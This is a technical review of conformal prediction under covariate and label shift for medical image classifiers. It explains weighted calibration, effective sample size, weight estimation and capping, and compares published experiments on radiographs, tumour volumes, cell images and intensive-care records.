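Suppose we have one image from scanner A and one from scanner B, and we know that one came from the old hospital and the other from the new, but not which. The chance of drawing an A image at the old hospital and a B image at the new one is 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. The chance of the reverse is 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. The B image is therefore four times as likely as the A image to have come from the new hospital, which matches the ratio of their weights.

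The same holds for any number of cases. The joint density of n source cases and one target case equals the product of n+1 source densities, multiplied by the weight of the target case. The product of source densities doesn't depend on which case is the target, so each case's chance of being the target is proportional to its weight. Labels don't affect this chance, because the probability of a label given an image is the same at both hospitals.

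The true label's score is therefore a random draw from the weighted scores, so it is at or below their 1−α quantile with probability at least 1−α. Replacing the unknown score with infinity does not weaken this guarantee, because raising a score that is already above the quantile does not change the quantile.

Tibshirani and colleagues proved that, with the correct weights, coverage at the target is at least 1−α for any classifier, any score and any number of calibration images. This coverage is again marginal, and it can exceed 1−α by much more than the 1/(n+1) of ordinary calibration. In the example with a 90% coverage target, images from scanner B have 100% coverage because their prediction sets include every class.

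### Fewer effective images

Weighting makes the threshold depend heavily on a few images, so it varies more from one calibration set to another. A common rule of thumb gives the number of equally weighted images that would provide the same precision:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

For the nine calibration images, this is 9² / 13.5 = 6.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the rule on measurements of aerofoil noise. Under an artificial covariate shift, ordinary calibration covered 82.2% against a 90% target, and the correct weights raised this to 90.8%. Across 5,000 repetitions, coverage with the weights varied more than coverage from ordinary calibration without a shift. When ordinary calibration without a shift used a sample reduced to the effective sample size, its coverage varied by almost exactly as much as the weighted coverage.

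The loss of precision can be severe when many features shift at once. *Sketched Calibration for Conformal Prediction under Covariate Shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) gives the effective sample size as the number of calibration images divided by the average squared weight under the source distribution. Suppose the image features are independent and normally distributed, and each one shifts by half a standard deviation. With 10 features, 1,000 calibration images have an effective sample size of about 82. With 20 features, it falls to about 7, and image networks commonly produce hundreds of features. This loss occurs even when the weights are exactly right, and Pournaderi proves that no other rule for choosing a threshold can avoid it on every problem.

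*Uncertainty Quantification With Multiple Sources* (Ying, Guo and colleagues, 2026) simulates what happens as the source and target become less alike. Overall coverage stayed above the intended 90%, but only because more and more of the prediction intervals were infinite. Coverage among the finite intervals fell below 90%.

### Estimating the weights from unlabelled images

Hospitals rarely know the density ratio, but a second classifier can estimate it. Pool the unlabelled images from both hospitals and train the second classifier to predict which hospital each image came from, using features from an image network. If it gives image x a probability g(x) of coming from the target, the estimated weight is the odds:

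ŵ(x) = g(x) / (1 − g(x))

In the scanner example, with equal numbers of images from the two hospitals, one third of the A images and two thirds of the B images come from the target. The odds are 0.5 and 2, which are the correct weights. (Unequal numbers multiply all the weights by the same constant, which doesn't matter.)

The odds are very sensitive to overconfidence. Raising g(x) from 0.99 to 0.999 raises the weight from 99 to 999.

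Lei and Candès (2020), in *Conformal Inference of Counterfactuals and Individual Treatment Effects*, bounded the damage from wrong weights. If separate data supplied the estimates, and both sets of weights average 1 at the source, then

coverage ≥ 1 − α − ½ · (average of |ŵ(x) − w(x)| at the source)

Suppose the estimated weights in the scanner example were 0.75 and 1.5 instead of 0.5 and 2. The average error would be one third, so coverage could fall by up to 17 percentage points. With no weights, it could fall by up to 33 points. These are worst cases, and wrong weights would not reduce coverage if the two scanners' scores had the same distribution. A hospital can't calculate its own bound, because that requires the true weights.

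Accurate class probabilities can also make the weights unnecessary. As Romano and colleagues noticed, when the classifier's probabilities are the true ones, the randomised APS score of the true label is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever the image. A threshold of 0.90 then gives 90% coverage for every image, so the mix of images doesn't matter. But a hospital can't count on the probabilities being accurate for images from an unfamiliar scanner.

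### When no old image resembles the new ones

Suppose the old hospital used only scanner A, the new one uses only scanner C, and the second classifier can always tell their images apart. Every calibration image then has a 0 probability of coming from the new hospital, so its weight is 0. Every new image has a probability of 1, so its weight is 1/0, which is undefined. If the software treats that weight as infinite, every prediction set contains every label.

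Limiting the probabilities doesn't solve the problem. Tibshirani and colleagues kept them between 0.01 and 0.99 for one of their models, because about 2% were exactly 1. With scanners A and C, each calibration image would then have a weight of 1/99 and the new image a weight of 99. At a 90% target, every set would still contain every label unless the hospital had at least 88,209 calibration images. Because the calibration images all have the same weight, having far more than that would bring the threshold close to the unweighted one, and the method would not correct for the shift.

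Such separation is normal for images. Ying and colleagues consider overlap between source and target almost impossible for raw images because the data have so many dimensions. If two scanners differ even slightly in noise or colour, a flexible classifier can separate their images perfectly. A classifier that distinguishes source from target more accurately can therefore produce less useful weights.

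Their remedy is to compute the weights from a smaller set of features. These features must retain everything in the image that is relevant to the label, and every combination of them found at the target must also occur at the source. Meeting one condition can make the other harder to meet, because features detailed enough to show small lesions may also reveal the scanner. Unlabelled images can be used to test for this overlap, but testing whether the features retain enough information requires labels from the target.

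Pournaderi shows what happens when the features used for weighting leave out too much. Suppose the only feature is whether a lesion is visible. At the source, half of the photographs without a visible lesion come from a sharp camera, and 2% of those patients have the disease. The other half come from a blurry camera, and 20% of those patients have it, so the overall rate is 11%. The new hospital has only the blurry camera, so its rate for such photographs is 20%. Weights based on this feature cannot correct the difference, because the feature is the same for both cameras. The covariate shift in the images has become a change in the distribution of the label given the feature. Pournaderi proves that the guaranteed coverage falls by no more than the average size of such changes.

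If the hospital keeps its existing classifier and uses the smaller set of features only for the weights, the distribution of the scores given those features must stay the same. A classifier whose scores depend on colour could break this condition if the features omit colour, even when colour is unrelated to the disease.

Labelled archives from several hospitals make overlap easier to achieve. Ying and colleagues consider pooling the archives, so that each new image needs to resemble images from only one of the hospitals. The pooled images are not quite independent draws from one distribution, and the guarantee is lower to account for this. Alternatively, each archive can produce its own weighted set at a 95% target, and the final set contains every label that appears in more than half of these sets. This keeps 90% coverage but tends to give larger sets than necessary.

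### Weights for a change in disease frequency

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*, adapted the method to label shift, in which only the disease frequencies change. The weight of a calibration image then depends on its label:

w(y) = (frequency of class y at the target) / (frequency of class y at the source)

If a disease affects 20% of patients at the source and 50% at the target, diseased images have a weight of 2.5 and healthy ones 0.625. The rest of the procedure is the same, except that the new image's weight depends on the label being considered, so each label has a slightly different threshold. With these weights, 366 calibration images have an effective sample size of about 234. Each class has a single weight, so there is much less to estimate than under covariate shift.

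The target frequencies are unknown, but the classifier's own answers can reveal them. At the source, suppose it flags 80% of diseased patients and 10% of healthy ones. At the target, it flags 45% of all patients. If π is the share of diseased patients there,

0.10 · (1 − π) + 0.80 · π = 0.45

so π = 0.50. With more classes, this becomes a set of linear equations, μ = Cw. Here μ lists how often the classifier gives each answer at the target, and C is the confusion matrix, which records how often each answer and each true class occur together at the source.

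The equations have a unique solution only if the classifier's answers distinguish the classes, and every disease at the target must also occur at the source. A weak classifier also magnifies errors. In the example, an error in the 45% is multiplied by 1/0.7, or about 1.4, in the estimate of π. The multiplier would be 10 if the classifier flagged 55% of diseased patients and 45% of healthy ones.

Coverage is at least 1−α for any sample size when the weights use the true class frequencies. If the frequencies are estimated, Podkopaev and Ramdas prove this only as the sample size goes to infinity. Class-wise (Mondrian) thresholds don't require estimating the frequencies and give a stronger guarantee, so weights are mainly useful when the rare classes have too few calibration images for separate thresholds.

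### Which assumption fits a new hospital

Covariate shift is more plausible when readers assign the label from the image, and label shift is more plausible when the label comes from a biopsy. The covariate shift assumption can fail for biopsy labels because the result may depend on something the image doesn't show. For example, if lesions that look the same are more often cancerous in older patients, the probability of cancer given the image is higher in an older population.

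Podkopaev and Ramdas's example of label shift is a predictor trained in ordinary times and used in a pandemic. Moving from a screening programme to a referral clinic is a less certain example, because referred patients may have more advanced disease that looks different.

Choosing the wrong assumption matters, because the two generally contradict each other. Suppose that 30% of patients with a certain image have the disease at the source. Under the label shift above, from 20% to 50% diseased, Bayes' rule gives

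(2.5 × 0.30) / (2.5 × 0.30 + 0.625 × 0.70) = 63%

at the target. Covariate-shift weights assume that the figure is still 30%.

Both assumptions can fail when a clinic has more disease and a new scanner. Suppose the disease frequency rises from 20% to 50%, but the new scanner produces blurrier images, so the classifier flags only 60% of diseased patients instead of 80%. It then flags 35% of all patients, and the equation above gives a disease frequency of 36% instead of 50%. The diseased images therefore get a weight of 1.8 instead of the 2.5 needed to correct for the change in frequency. Even a weight of 2.5 would not fix coverage, because the old diseased images no longer represent the new ones. The move from APTOS to IDRiD probably combined changes of this kind.

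Unlabelled images alone are not enough to maintain coverage under every distribution shift. Two hospitals could receive identical images but grade them by different rules. Any method that adapts using only these unlabelled images would produce the same prediction sets for both hospitals, but coverage could be good at one and poor at the other.

### Weights chosen in advance

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, take a different approach that makes no assumption about the kind of shift. The user gives each calibration case a fixed weight between 0 and 1 before seeing the data, and the new case has a weight of 1. Their bound uses the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. For independent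 cases,

loss of coverage ≤ 2 · Σ w̃ᵢ · dᵢ

where w̃ᵢ is case i's share of the total weight and dᵢ is the distance between its distribution and that of the new case.

Suppose a hospital has 100 labelled images of its own and 900 from elsewhere, at a distance of 0.2. The bound and the effective sample size at a 90% target are as follows.

| Weight of each outside image | Guaranteed coverage | Effective sample size |
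|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.0% | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 71.2% | 331 |
| 0.01 | 86.7% | 119 |
| 0 | 90.0% | 100 |

The bound is pessimistic. Wang and Goel (2026) note in *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* that ordinary calibration on outside images alone loses at most the distance itself in coverage, here 20 points. Even so, the outside images add little to the guarantee once a hospital has a hundred labeled images of its own.

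The bound also holds if the distance between the images is replaced by the distance between the scores. This helps because images from two scanners may not overlap at all even when the scores of their true labels are nearly the same. But measuring the distance between the scores requires labels from the target distribution.

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* points out that if the data distribution hasn't changed, fixed weights keep coverage at 1−α or above, whatever their values. Weights from an estimated density ratio don't have this guarantee. Fixed weights are best suited to gradual drift, where the most recent cases are the most relevant. If each case has 0.99 times the weight of the case after it, a long archive is equivalent to about 199 equally weighted cases.

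### Fitting a threshold without the density ratio

*Likelihood-Ratio Regularized Quantile Regression* (Joshi, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025) introduces LR-QR, a method that avoids estimating the density ratio. It replaces the single threshold with a function h(x) that gives each image its own threshold.

It starts from the pinball loss, which penalises a threshold c for a score s as follows:

- (1−α)(s − c) if s is at or above c
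- α(c − s) if s is below c

At a 90% target, the loss is 0.09 when the threshold is 0.1 below a score and 0.01 when it is 0.1 above it. The constant threshold with the lowest average loss has 10% of the scores above it, so it is the ordinary 90% quantile.

When h can vary with the image, a small change to h from the minimum in any permitted direction leaves the loss the same to first order. If one of those directions is the density ratio w(x), then source coverage weighted by w, which equals target coverage, is exactly 1−α.

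Since w is unknown, LR-QR pulls a multiple of h towards it with a penalty on the squared distance between them:

average at source of (βh − w)² = (average at source of β²h²) − 2 · (average at target of βh) + constant

The middle term again uses the fact that a source average weighted by w is a target average. The constant doesn't affect the choice of h or β. The other terms require only the average of a known function over unlabelled images from each hospital, so the method never calculates w for any image. The penalty tends to raise the threshold for images that are more common at the target.

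Joshi and colleagues prove that coverage reaches its target with unlimited data if h comes from a linear family of functions that contains w. With limited data, a small error remains. The method still assumes covariate shift and needs overlap. If the features separate the two scanners perfectly and h is flexible enough, raising the threshold only on target images keeps lowering the penalty. The thresholds then grow without limit, and every set contains every label.

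### Capping the weights

Wang and Goel estimate the density ratio but cap it at B. They build the cap into the functions they fit, whereas Tibshirani and colleagues limited the probabilities after fitting. The cap makes the estimate more stable but underweights the images most typical of the target distribution. To compensate, the method raises the coverage level it aims for.

The amount is easy to estimate. True weights average 1 at the source, so the weight lost to the cap is

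Δ = 1 − (average capped weight at the source)

and the method calibrates at 1 − α + Δ, plus a small margin for estimation error. Suppose 1% of source images have a weight of 30 and the rest have 0.707. A cap of 25 lowers the average from 1 to 0.95, so a 90% target becomes 95%. The effective size of 1,000 calibration images rises from about 105 to 134. With a cap of 20, the target would be 100%, and every set would contain every label.

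Capping the weights helps more when very large ones are rare. In one of Wang and Goel's examples, the average squared weight is infinite, so the usual calculation gives an effective sample size of zero. A cap of 10 loses 2.5 points there, while ordinary calibration could lose up to 25.

Their guarantee also holds, with high probability, for the particular calibration set a hospital draws, which is stronger than a guarantee that holds on average over possible sets. It depends on the fitted family containing a good approximation to the true ratio, which the hospital can't check. The method also fails when the scanners are perfectly separable, because the capped weights at the source are then all close to 0, so Δ is close to 1 and the corrected target is far above 100%.

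### Matching averages and leaving some images out

Kernel mean matching directly chooses weights for the calibration images to make their weighted average features match the average features of the target images. It first transforms the features using a kernel so that the averages reflect the whole distribution. Each weight must lie between 0 and a maximum, and the weights must average about 1.

*KMM-CP* (Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun, 2026) proves a bound on the coverage error with two main parts. One grows with the remaining mismatch between the averages, and the other shrinks as the effective sample size grows. The second part is loose: at 95% confidence it is about 6.2 divided by the square root of the effective sample size, or 20 percentage points for an effective sample size of 1,000 images. Reducing it to 5 points would take more than 15,000. The bound helps explain why a close match and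 even weights both matter, but it is too weak to certify coverage at a hospital.

Their version also omits the infinite score for the new image, so the threshold is always finite. As a result, an image unlike anything at the source does not get a prediction set containing every label, which would have served as a warning.

The selective version leaves such images out. It gives each target image a second number between 0 and 1 for how much to include it, and the user sets the minimum average of these numbers. The method chooses these numbers and the calibration weights together, discards the target images with low numbers, and then repeats the matching on the rest.

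Coverage then applies only to the images that remain. If a hospital keeps 70% of its images, it needs another plan for the other 30%, such as sending them to a specialist. The discarded images will tend to be those least like the old data, so most of them could come from a new scanner. Discarding them may be safest, but it would leave the hospital without prediction sets for that scanner.

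## Tests of weighted calibration on medical and biological images

A hospital has to estimate its weights and guess what kind of shift it faces, so only experiments can show how much coverage weighted calibration recovers in practice. Few published experiments test it on clinical image classification. Most of the evidence is indirect and comes from measurements of tumours and lesions, laboratory images of cells, and non-image data.

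### Chest radiographs with a changed mix of diseases

Si, Park and colleagues (2023) tested weighted calibration in *PAC Prediction Sets Under Label Shift*, using ChestX-ray, a public collection of chest radiographs, and weights that account for changed disease frequencies. Ordinary prediction sets met their coverage guarantee before the frequencies changed but not afterwards, while the weighted sets met it in both settings.

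Their method also deals with errors in the estimated frequencies. In an experiment on non-medical data, Podkopaev and Ramdas got close to nominal coverage with the true frequencies and slightly worse coverage with estimated ones. Si and colleagues allow for this error as follows:

1. Put a confidence interval around each entry of the confusion matrix, and around how often the classifier gives each answer at the target.
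2. Solve the equations for the weights using these intervals, so that each weight also comes out as an interval.
3. Choose a threshold that is safe for any weights within their intervals.

In the earlier example, a disease affects 20% of patients at the source and the classifier flags 45% of patients at the target. With 500 labelled source images and 1,000 unlabelled target images, the 95% intervals for the share of patients flagged would be about 71% to 87% for diseased patients, 7% to 13% for healthy patients, and 42% to 48% for all target patients. The disease frequency at the target could then be between 39% and 64%, and the weight of a diseased image between 2.0 and 3.2. A threshold that is safe across that range of weights gives larger prediction sets than one based on the single estimate of 2.5.

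In return, the coverage guarantee holds with high probability for the particular calibration set the hospital draws, even though the frequencies are estimates. *From matrix inversion to constraints* (2026) gives a finite-sample guarantee for conformal sets in a similar way and shows that a smaller confidence region for the weights leads to smaller sets.

All the radiographs came from one collection, so the test gives little evidence about a hospital whose scanner has also changed. Mehrtens and colleagues suggest using the hospital's own patient records from past years as a simpler source of weights. Records would remove the error in estimating the frequencies, but they can't show whether each disease still looks the same.

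### Brain tumour volumes

The nearest medical evidence beyond classification comes from segmentation, in which a network outlines a structure in a scan. The structure's volume is calculated from the outline, and conformal prediction puts an interval around that volume. In *Robust Conformal Volume Estimation in 3D Medical Images*, Lambert, Forbes and colleagues (2024) trained a network to produce cautious, balanced and generous outlines. The cautious and generous outlines give the lower and upper ends of an initial interval, and calibration finds the margin to add at both ends.

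Lambert and colleagues used MRI scans of two kinds of brain tumour, glioblastoma and meningioma. Patients with glioblastoma made up 30% of those used for training and calibration, but 82% of those in the shifted test set. They call this a real-world shift, although they created it themselves by changing the mix of real scans.

To estimate the weights, they averaged the network's internal features over each scan to get 64 numbers per patient, then trained a simple classifier on those numbers to separate calibration patients from test patients. For comparison, they computed weights from the true tumour type. The table shows the results at a 90% target with 250 calibration patients, averaged over 250 repetitions.

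| Tumour region | Weights | Coverage | Interval width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necrosis (dead tissue) | None | 80.2% | 6.2 mL |
| Necrosis | Network features | 88.9% | 12.4 mL |
| Necrosis | True tumour type | 89.5% | 13.0 mL |
| Oedema (swelling) | None | 80.6% | 26.2 mL |
| Oedema | Network features | 85.5% | 32.9 mL |
| Oedema | True tumour type | 89.6% | 39.7 mL |
| Enhancing tumour | None | 81.3% | 7.0 mL |
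| Enhancing tumour | Network features | 86.2% | 8.6 mL |
| Enhancing tumour | True tumour type | 87.3% | 9.0 mL |

Weights computed from the network's features recovered nearly all the lost coverage for necrosis, but only a little over half for the other two regions. This doubled the width of the necrosis intervals. Weighting doesn't change the network's volume estimates, so it can raise coverage only by widening the intervals.

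Even weighting by the true tumour type left coverage of enhancing tumour almost three percentage points below the target. The original division of patients may explain the shortfall. Every repetition used the same shifted test patients and drew its calibration patients from the same 500, so repeating the experiment could not average out the effect of an unlucky division.

This shift was fairly easy to correct. Both tumour types were common in the calibration set, so no true weight exceeded about 2.7, and 250 patients were still equivalent to about 110 equally weighted ones. With a new scanner, the weights have no such limit, and Lambert and colleagues expect the method to handle only moderate shifts.

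A second test used artificial images of spheres, with more noise in the test images. At a 95% target, coverage was 87.5% without weights, 93.4% with weights from network features and 95.2% with weights from the true noise level. The average interval width was 95 cubic millimetres without weights, 129 with the feature weights and 153 with the noise weights.

### Areas of tissue and skin lesions

*COMPASS* (Cheung, Veeraraghavan and Balakrishnan, 2026) constructs prediction intervals for the area of a structure in a two-dimensional image. It perturbs the network's internal features in the direction that changes the predicted area most. The nonconformity score is the size of the perturbation needed to bring the true area inside the interval.

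The COMPASS study tested weighting on microscope images of colorectal tissue and on the HAM10000 skin lesion images, with a 90% coverage target. It created both shifts artificially, making difficult cases more common in the colorectal test set and less common in the skin lesion test set. The paper's text and one of its captions are inconsistent about which share of each class went to which set. The table compares the main version of COMPASS with the three-outline method of Lambert and colleagues. Each image has 16,384 pixels.

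| Images | Method | Weights | Coverage | Interval width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorectal | COMPASS | None | 88.6% | 1,810 pixels |
| Colorectal | COMPASS | Network features | 90.9% | 1,916 pixels |
| Colorectal | COMPASS | True class | 91.1% | 2,055 pixels |
| Colorectal | Three outlines | None | 87.1% | 1,993 pixels |
| Colorectal | Three outlines | Network features | 88.4% | 2,197 pixels |
| Skin | COMPASS | None | 94.0% | 2,183 pixels |
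| Skin | COMPASS | Network features | 91.9% | 1,573 pixels |
| Skin | COMPASS | True class | 89.6% | 1,318 pixels |
| Skin | Three outlines | None | 94.5% | 3,400 pixels |
| Skin | Three outlines | Network features | 91.9% | 2,030 pixels |

When the new cases are easier than the old ones, as in the skin tests, weighting removes unnecessary width. It removed more than a quarter for COMPASS.

The colorectal results are weaker evidence because the shift reduced coverage so little to begin with. Cheung and colleagues conclude that only COMPASS, with weights from the network's features or their gradients, maintained its coverage under both shifts, but their figures don't support such a sharp distinction. On the colorectal images, the gradient-weighted version that they count as a success had the same coverage, 89.6%, as a simpler version of COMPASS that they count as a failure.

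Their rule, like KMM-CP's, leaves out the new image's own weight, so the intervals are always finite but the exact guarantee no longer applies.

### Brain scans from other institutions

Alijani, Aghaee Meibodi and Najjaran (2026) studied a more realistic shift in *Quantifying Volumetric Risk*. They calibrated tumour volumes on 66 patients from BraTS 2020, a public collection of brain MRI scans, and tested on 73 patients from other institutions. Their class-aware method calibrates the lower and upper margins separately, then multiplies each by a factor of at least 1 that depends on how the network tends to err on that tumour region. The target coverage was again 90%.

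| Method | Necrosis | Oedema | Enhancing tumour | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | 84.9% | 78.1% | 97.3% | 10.8 mL |
| Weighted, equal margins | 90.4% | 86.3% | 100.0% | 9.7 mL |
| Weighted, separate margins | 87.7% | 84.9% | 89.0% | 6.7 mL |
| Weighted, class-aware | 90.4% | 90.4% | 90.4% | 8.5 mL |

The first two rows show the effect of weighting alone. Weighting raised coverage and narrowed the intervals in all three regions, which the paper doesn't explain. This is possible in principle because weighted margins can vary between patients. If every patient got the same margin, each narrower interval would lie inside the wider one, so coverage couldn't rise.

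The gains are also small in absolute terms, at four, six and two patients out of 73. The classifier behind the weights had 256 features and only 139 patients to learn from, so the weights themselves must be rough. (Wang and Goel warn that learned weights tend to be too high where the source has few examples.)

The class-aware method covered 66 of the 73 patients in every region, which is more even than chance would usually produce. Its advantage over separate margins came from the multiplying factors, the largest of which was 2.54. Those factors depend on the network's errors on validation data from before the shift, so they add a safety margin but don't measure the shift. Alijani and colleagues acknowledge that a single split of 73 patients is too little data to show whether the difference is real.

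They also created CT scans with a generative model and changed its settings for the test set. The class-aware method's coverage was 91% for the liver and 90% for the kidneys and spleen. Weighting with equal margins gave 98%, 89% and 84%, respectively. The class-aware intervals were 8% to 12% narrower. The experiment had no unweighted comparison, so it can't show what weighting contributed.

### Cells from different experimental batches

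The most informative comparison for classification uses RxRx1, a dataset of fluorescence microscope images of cells from 51 experiments. The task is to identify which of 1,339 genetic treatments the cells received. Lighting and cell shape vary between experiments. Joshi and colleagues took a network trained on 37 of the experiments and used the other 14 to test LR-QR, their method for fitting a threshold without estimating the density ratio.

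Each of the 14 experiments served as the target once, with the other 13 as the labelled source. Half of the target images, without their labels, helped set the threshold or the weights, and the other half were used to measure coverage. The table gives the distance between actual coverage and the intended 90%, averaged over all 14 experiments.

| Method | Average distance from 90% |
|---|---|
| Ordinary split conformal | 5.36 points |
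| Distributionally robust (prepares for a range of possible shifts) | 5.25 points |
| Weighted | 4.03 points |
| Doubly robust (also models the scores of each image) | 2.62 points |
| LR-QR | 1.56 points |

Standard weighting removed a quarter of the coverage error, while LR-QR removed about 70% with sets of similar size. This is good evidence that the density ratio is hard to estimate from image features, and that a method can do better by not estimating it. But the error measure treats coverage above and below the target alike, so it doesn't show how often coverage fell below the target.

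These methods are probably better suited to identifying treatments than to making diagnoses. Experimenters know which treatment they applied, whereas two doctors can grade the same photograph differently. With 13 source experiments, a new one is also likely to resemble some of the old ones, while a hospital may have only one source. Joshi and colleagues assume that the probability of each treatment given an image is the same in every experiment, an assumption that could fail with a blurrier clinical scanner. With 1,339 possible labels, a prediction set can also grow considerably and still be informative, which is impossible with five grades of retinopathy.

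### When weighting changes nothing

Yasar, Yagin and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification*, found that weighting did not improve coverage, although they used gene activity data rather than images. They trained a classifier to separate two subtypes of pancreatic cancer in a cohort of 140 tumours, then tested it on 150 tumours from another cohort. At a 95% target, Mondrian sets covered 84.7% of the tumours both with and without weights.

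The figures match because, in both versions, 149 of the 150 sets contained one label and the other was empty. When every set has a single label, coverage equals the classifier's accuracy, which was about 85%. Weighting could have helped only by raising a threshold enough to add a second label to some sets.

Several features of the study made that unlikely. It had only 21 calibration tumours, nine of them in the smaller class, so the exact rule would have put both labels in every set. The researchers' version omits the infinite score, so its threshold can never exceed the largest calibration score, whatever the weights. They also adjusted the classifier's probabilities with a step function fitted to 28 tumours, which leaves few distinct values. A threshold can then move without changing any set, and unweighted coverage was 84.7% at the 90% and 80% targets too.

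The weights may also have been nearly equal. A classifier that used the subtype-defining genes to distinguish the two cohorts scored 0.58, when guessing would score 0.5, and the researchers capped the largest weights. They also assigned each tumour's subtype by comparing the tumour with the rest of its cohort, so the same tumour could have received different labels in the two cohorts, which weighting the old tumours cannot correct.

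With 70 calibration tumours from the original cohort, unweighted coverage was 93.3% at a 95% target and 82.0% at a 90% target. This suggests that the small calibration set was not the only problem, but the evidence is weak because there were so few tumours. Weighted sets built with this larger calibration set would have been a fairer test of weighting, but Yasar and colleagues don't report them.

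The paper reports recalibrating on 37 labelled tumours from the new cohort, but it also says that 42 of these were in the smaller class, so at least one number is wrong. Coverage rose to 98.4% at the 95% target, but 61% of the prediction sets contained both labels or neither. At an 80% target, coverage was 89.3% and only 6.5% of sets were uninformative in this way.

### Patient records from real pairs of hospitals

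The largest test of weighting between real hospitals also uses no images. In *Safe and reliable transport of prediction models to new healthcare settings*, Tuwani and Beam (2023) used intensive-care records from the United States and moved models between many pairs of hospitals. The target coverage was 90%, and the table shows how often coverage fell below it.

| Prediction | Pairs below target, unweighted | Pairs below target, weighted | Average set size, unweighted | Average set size, weighted |
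|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 63% | 5% | 1.31 labels | 1.64 labels |
| Type of illness | 78% | 27% | 4.85 labels | 6.81 labels |
| Remaining length of stay | 60% | 10% | 7.9 days | 34.0 days |

Weighting clearly restored coverage for most pairs, even where the unweighted sets fell 30 points short, but it made the predictions less precise. If no sets were empty, the share of patients whose set contained both "survives" and "dies" rose from 31% to 64%. A 34-day interval for the remaining stay in intensive care is of little use for planning, and the sets for type of illness often included every option.

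A classifier could tell patients from two hospitals apart with an average score of 0.94, so the weights must have been concentrated on a few source patients, which would explain the wide prediction sets. A hospital that weights its images can expect the same trade-off.

Tuwani and Beam also checked coverage in six ethnic groups. For predictions of death, the unweighted sets reached the target in one group and the weighted sets in five. For length of stay, weighting improved coverage but didn't bring it up to the target.

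### How the designs compare

| Study | Shift | Weights fitted on | Uninformative sets | Coverage reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lambert and colleagues | Artificial | Calibration and test patients | Not applicable (volumes) | By tumour region |
| Cheung and colleagues | Artificial | Calibration and test images | Not applicable (areas) | Overall |
| Alijani and colleagues | Real, other institutions | Calibration and test patients | Not applicable (volumes) | By tumour region |
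| Joshi and colleagues | Real, other experiments | A separate half of the target images | Average set size only | By experiment |
| Yasar and colleagues | Real, another cohort | Both cohorts, including test tumours | 1 in 150 | Overall |
| Tuwani and Beam | Real, other hospitals | Patients of both hospitals | Frequent in one task | By hospital pair and ethnicity |

The two artificial shifts only changed the mix of known types, so every test case had counterparts in the calibration set. Real shifts don't guarantee this, and the results under them are less consistent.

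Fitting the weights on the test images uses no labels, but a hospital can't do this for future patients because it has to set its threshold before they arrive. A flexible classifier can also memorise which images belong to the test set, which inflates their weights and widens the intervals. Lambert and colleagues limited this with cross-validation, while Joshi and colleagues avoided it by keeping the images used to fit the weights separate from the test images.

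Coverage by tumour region is not class-conditional coverage, because every patient's scan can contribute to all three regions. Lambert and colleagues could have reported coverage separately for glioblastoma and meningioma patients, which would have shown whether weighting maintained coverage in both groups. Yasar and colleagues set separate thresholds for the two subtypes but report only overall coverage.

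### What a convincing test would contain

A convincing test would move a diagnostic classifier between hospitals, using several real pairs. It would estimate the weights from unlabelled images taken in one period and measure coverage on later patients. The same panel of readers would regrade a sample from each hospital, so that a coverage failure caused by different grading habits would not be mistaken for a failure of the weights.

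Weighting usually raises coverage by enlarging the prediction sets, and a hospital can do that more simply by raising its target from 90% to 95%. Tests should therefore compare weighted sets with unweighted sets of the same average size, as well as with the usual unweighted threshold. They should also include a threshold calibrated on 50 or 100 local labels, since the reason to use weights is to avoid that labelling.

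Each result should include the average set size, the share of sets that contain every label, and the effective sample size. *In-Context Graphical Inference* (2026), a paper from outside medicine, reports the effective sample size alongside coverage to check whether a few cases have most of the total weight. Results should also include coverage for each diagnosis, with a confidence interval. Measuring 90% coverage of severe retinopathy to within five percentage points takes about 140 severe cases, or about 2,800 photographs if 5% of patients have severe disease.

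Public data would be enough for a first test. Chutani and Yalavarthy have already compared old thresholds with locally recalibrated ones when moving from the UCSD retinal scans to those from Noor Eye Hospital. Researchers could add a weighted threshold for the same network to that comparison without labelling any new scans.

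## Adjusting the threshold without target labels

Weighted calibration fails when no old image resembles the new ones, which can easily happen with a new scanner. Other methods use unlabelled images from the new hospital without estimating density ratios. Most of them measure how confident the classifier is on those images, or collect the labels it predicts, and adjust the threshold accordingly. Tests of these methods have mainly used variants of ImageNet and of CIFAR, a collection of small everyday photographs. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of any of them on clinical images. The closest results come from laboratory images of cells.

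Doula (2026) proves in *Conformal Calibration Transfer* that a method without target labels can guarantee coverage under every shift only if, in the worst case, its prediction sets average at least 1−α times the number of possible labels. For five retinopathy grades and a 90% target, that is 4.5 grades. Unlabelled images can't rule out a shift that makes all five grades equally likely for every image, in which case a set of k grades would contain the right one only k times in five.

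Coverage within each class has the same problem. Han and colleagues construct two targets with identical images. The same class needs a different threshold at each target, because its cases include harder images at one than at the other. Any label-free method that covers the class at both targets must return unnecessarily large sets at one, however many unlabelled images it has. The proof doesn't apply when something is known about the shift, so every useful method assumes something about it.

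### Recalibrating from the classifier's confidence

An early method of this kind comes from Yilmaz and Heckel (2022), in *Test-time recalibration of conformal predictors under distribution shift based on unlabeled examples*. It uses the classifier's confidence, meaning the probability of its top label. For a 90% target:

1. Find the confidence level that 10% of the new hospital's images fall below.
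2. Find the share of the old hospital's images that fall below the same level, and call it β.
3. Recalibrate on the old labelled images for a coverage of 1−β.

Suppose 10% of the new images have a confidence below 0.40, but only 4% of the old ones do. Then β is 0.04, and the new hospital uses the threshold that gave 96% coverage at the old one. The method also makes a second estimate of β, the share of new images whose confidence reaches the level of the top 10% of old ones, and uses the smaller of the two estimates.

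The method assumes that the classifier's confidence falls as much as its accuracy. Yilmaz and Heckel prove that coverage approaches the desired level as sample sizes grow, but only for a two-class model with two features, and they give no bound for real images. In their model, one feature is always predictive, and the other is related to the label differently in the source and target data.

On ImageNet-Sketch, a collection of drawings, the old threshold gave 64% coverage with APS and 38% with LAC, against a target of 90%. Recalibration closed much of the gap on this and other ImageNet variants. The main graphs for these datasets show coverage but not set size.

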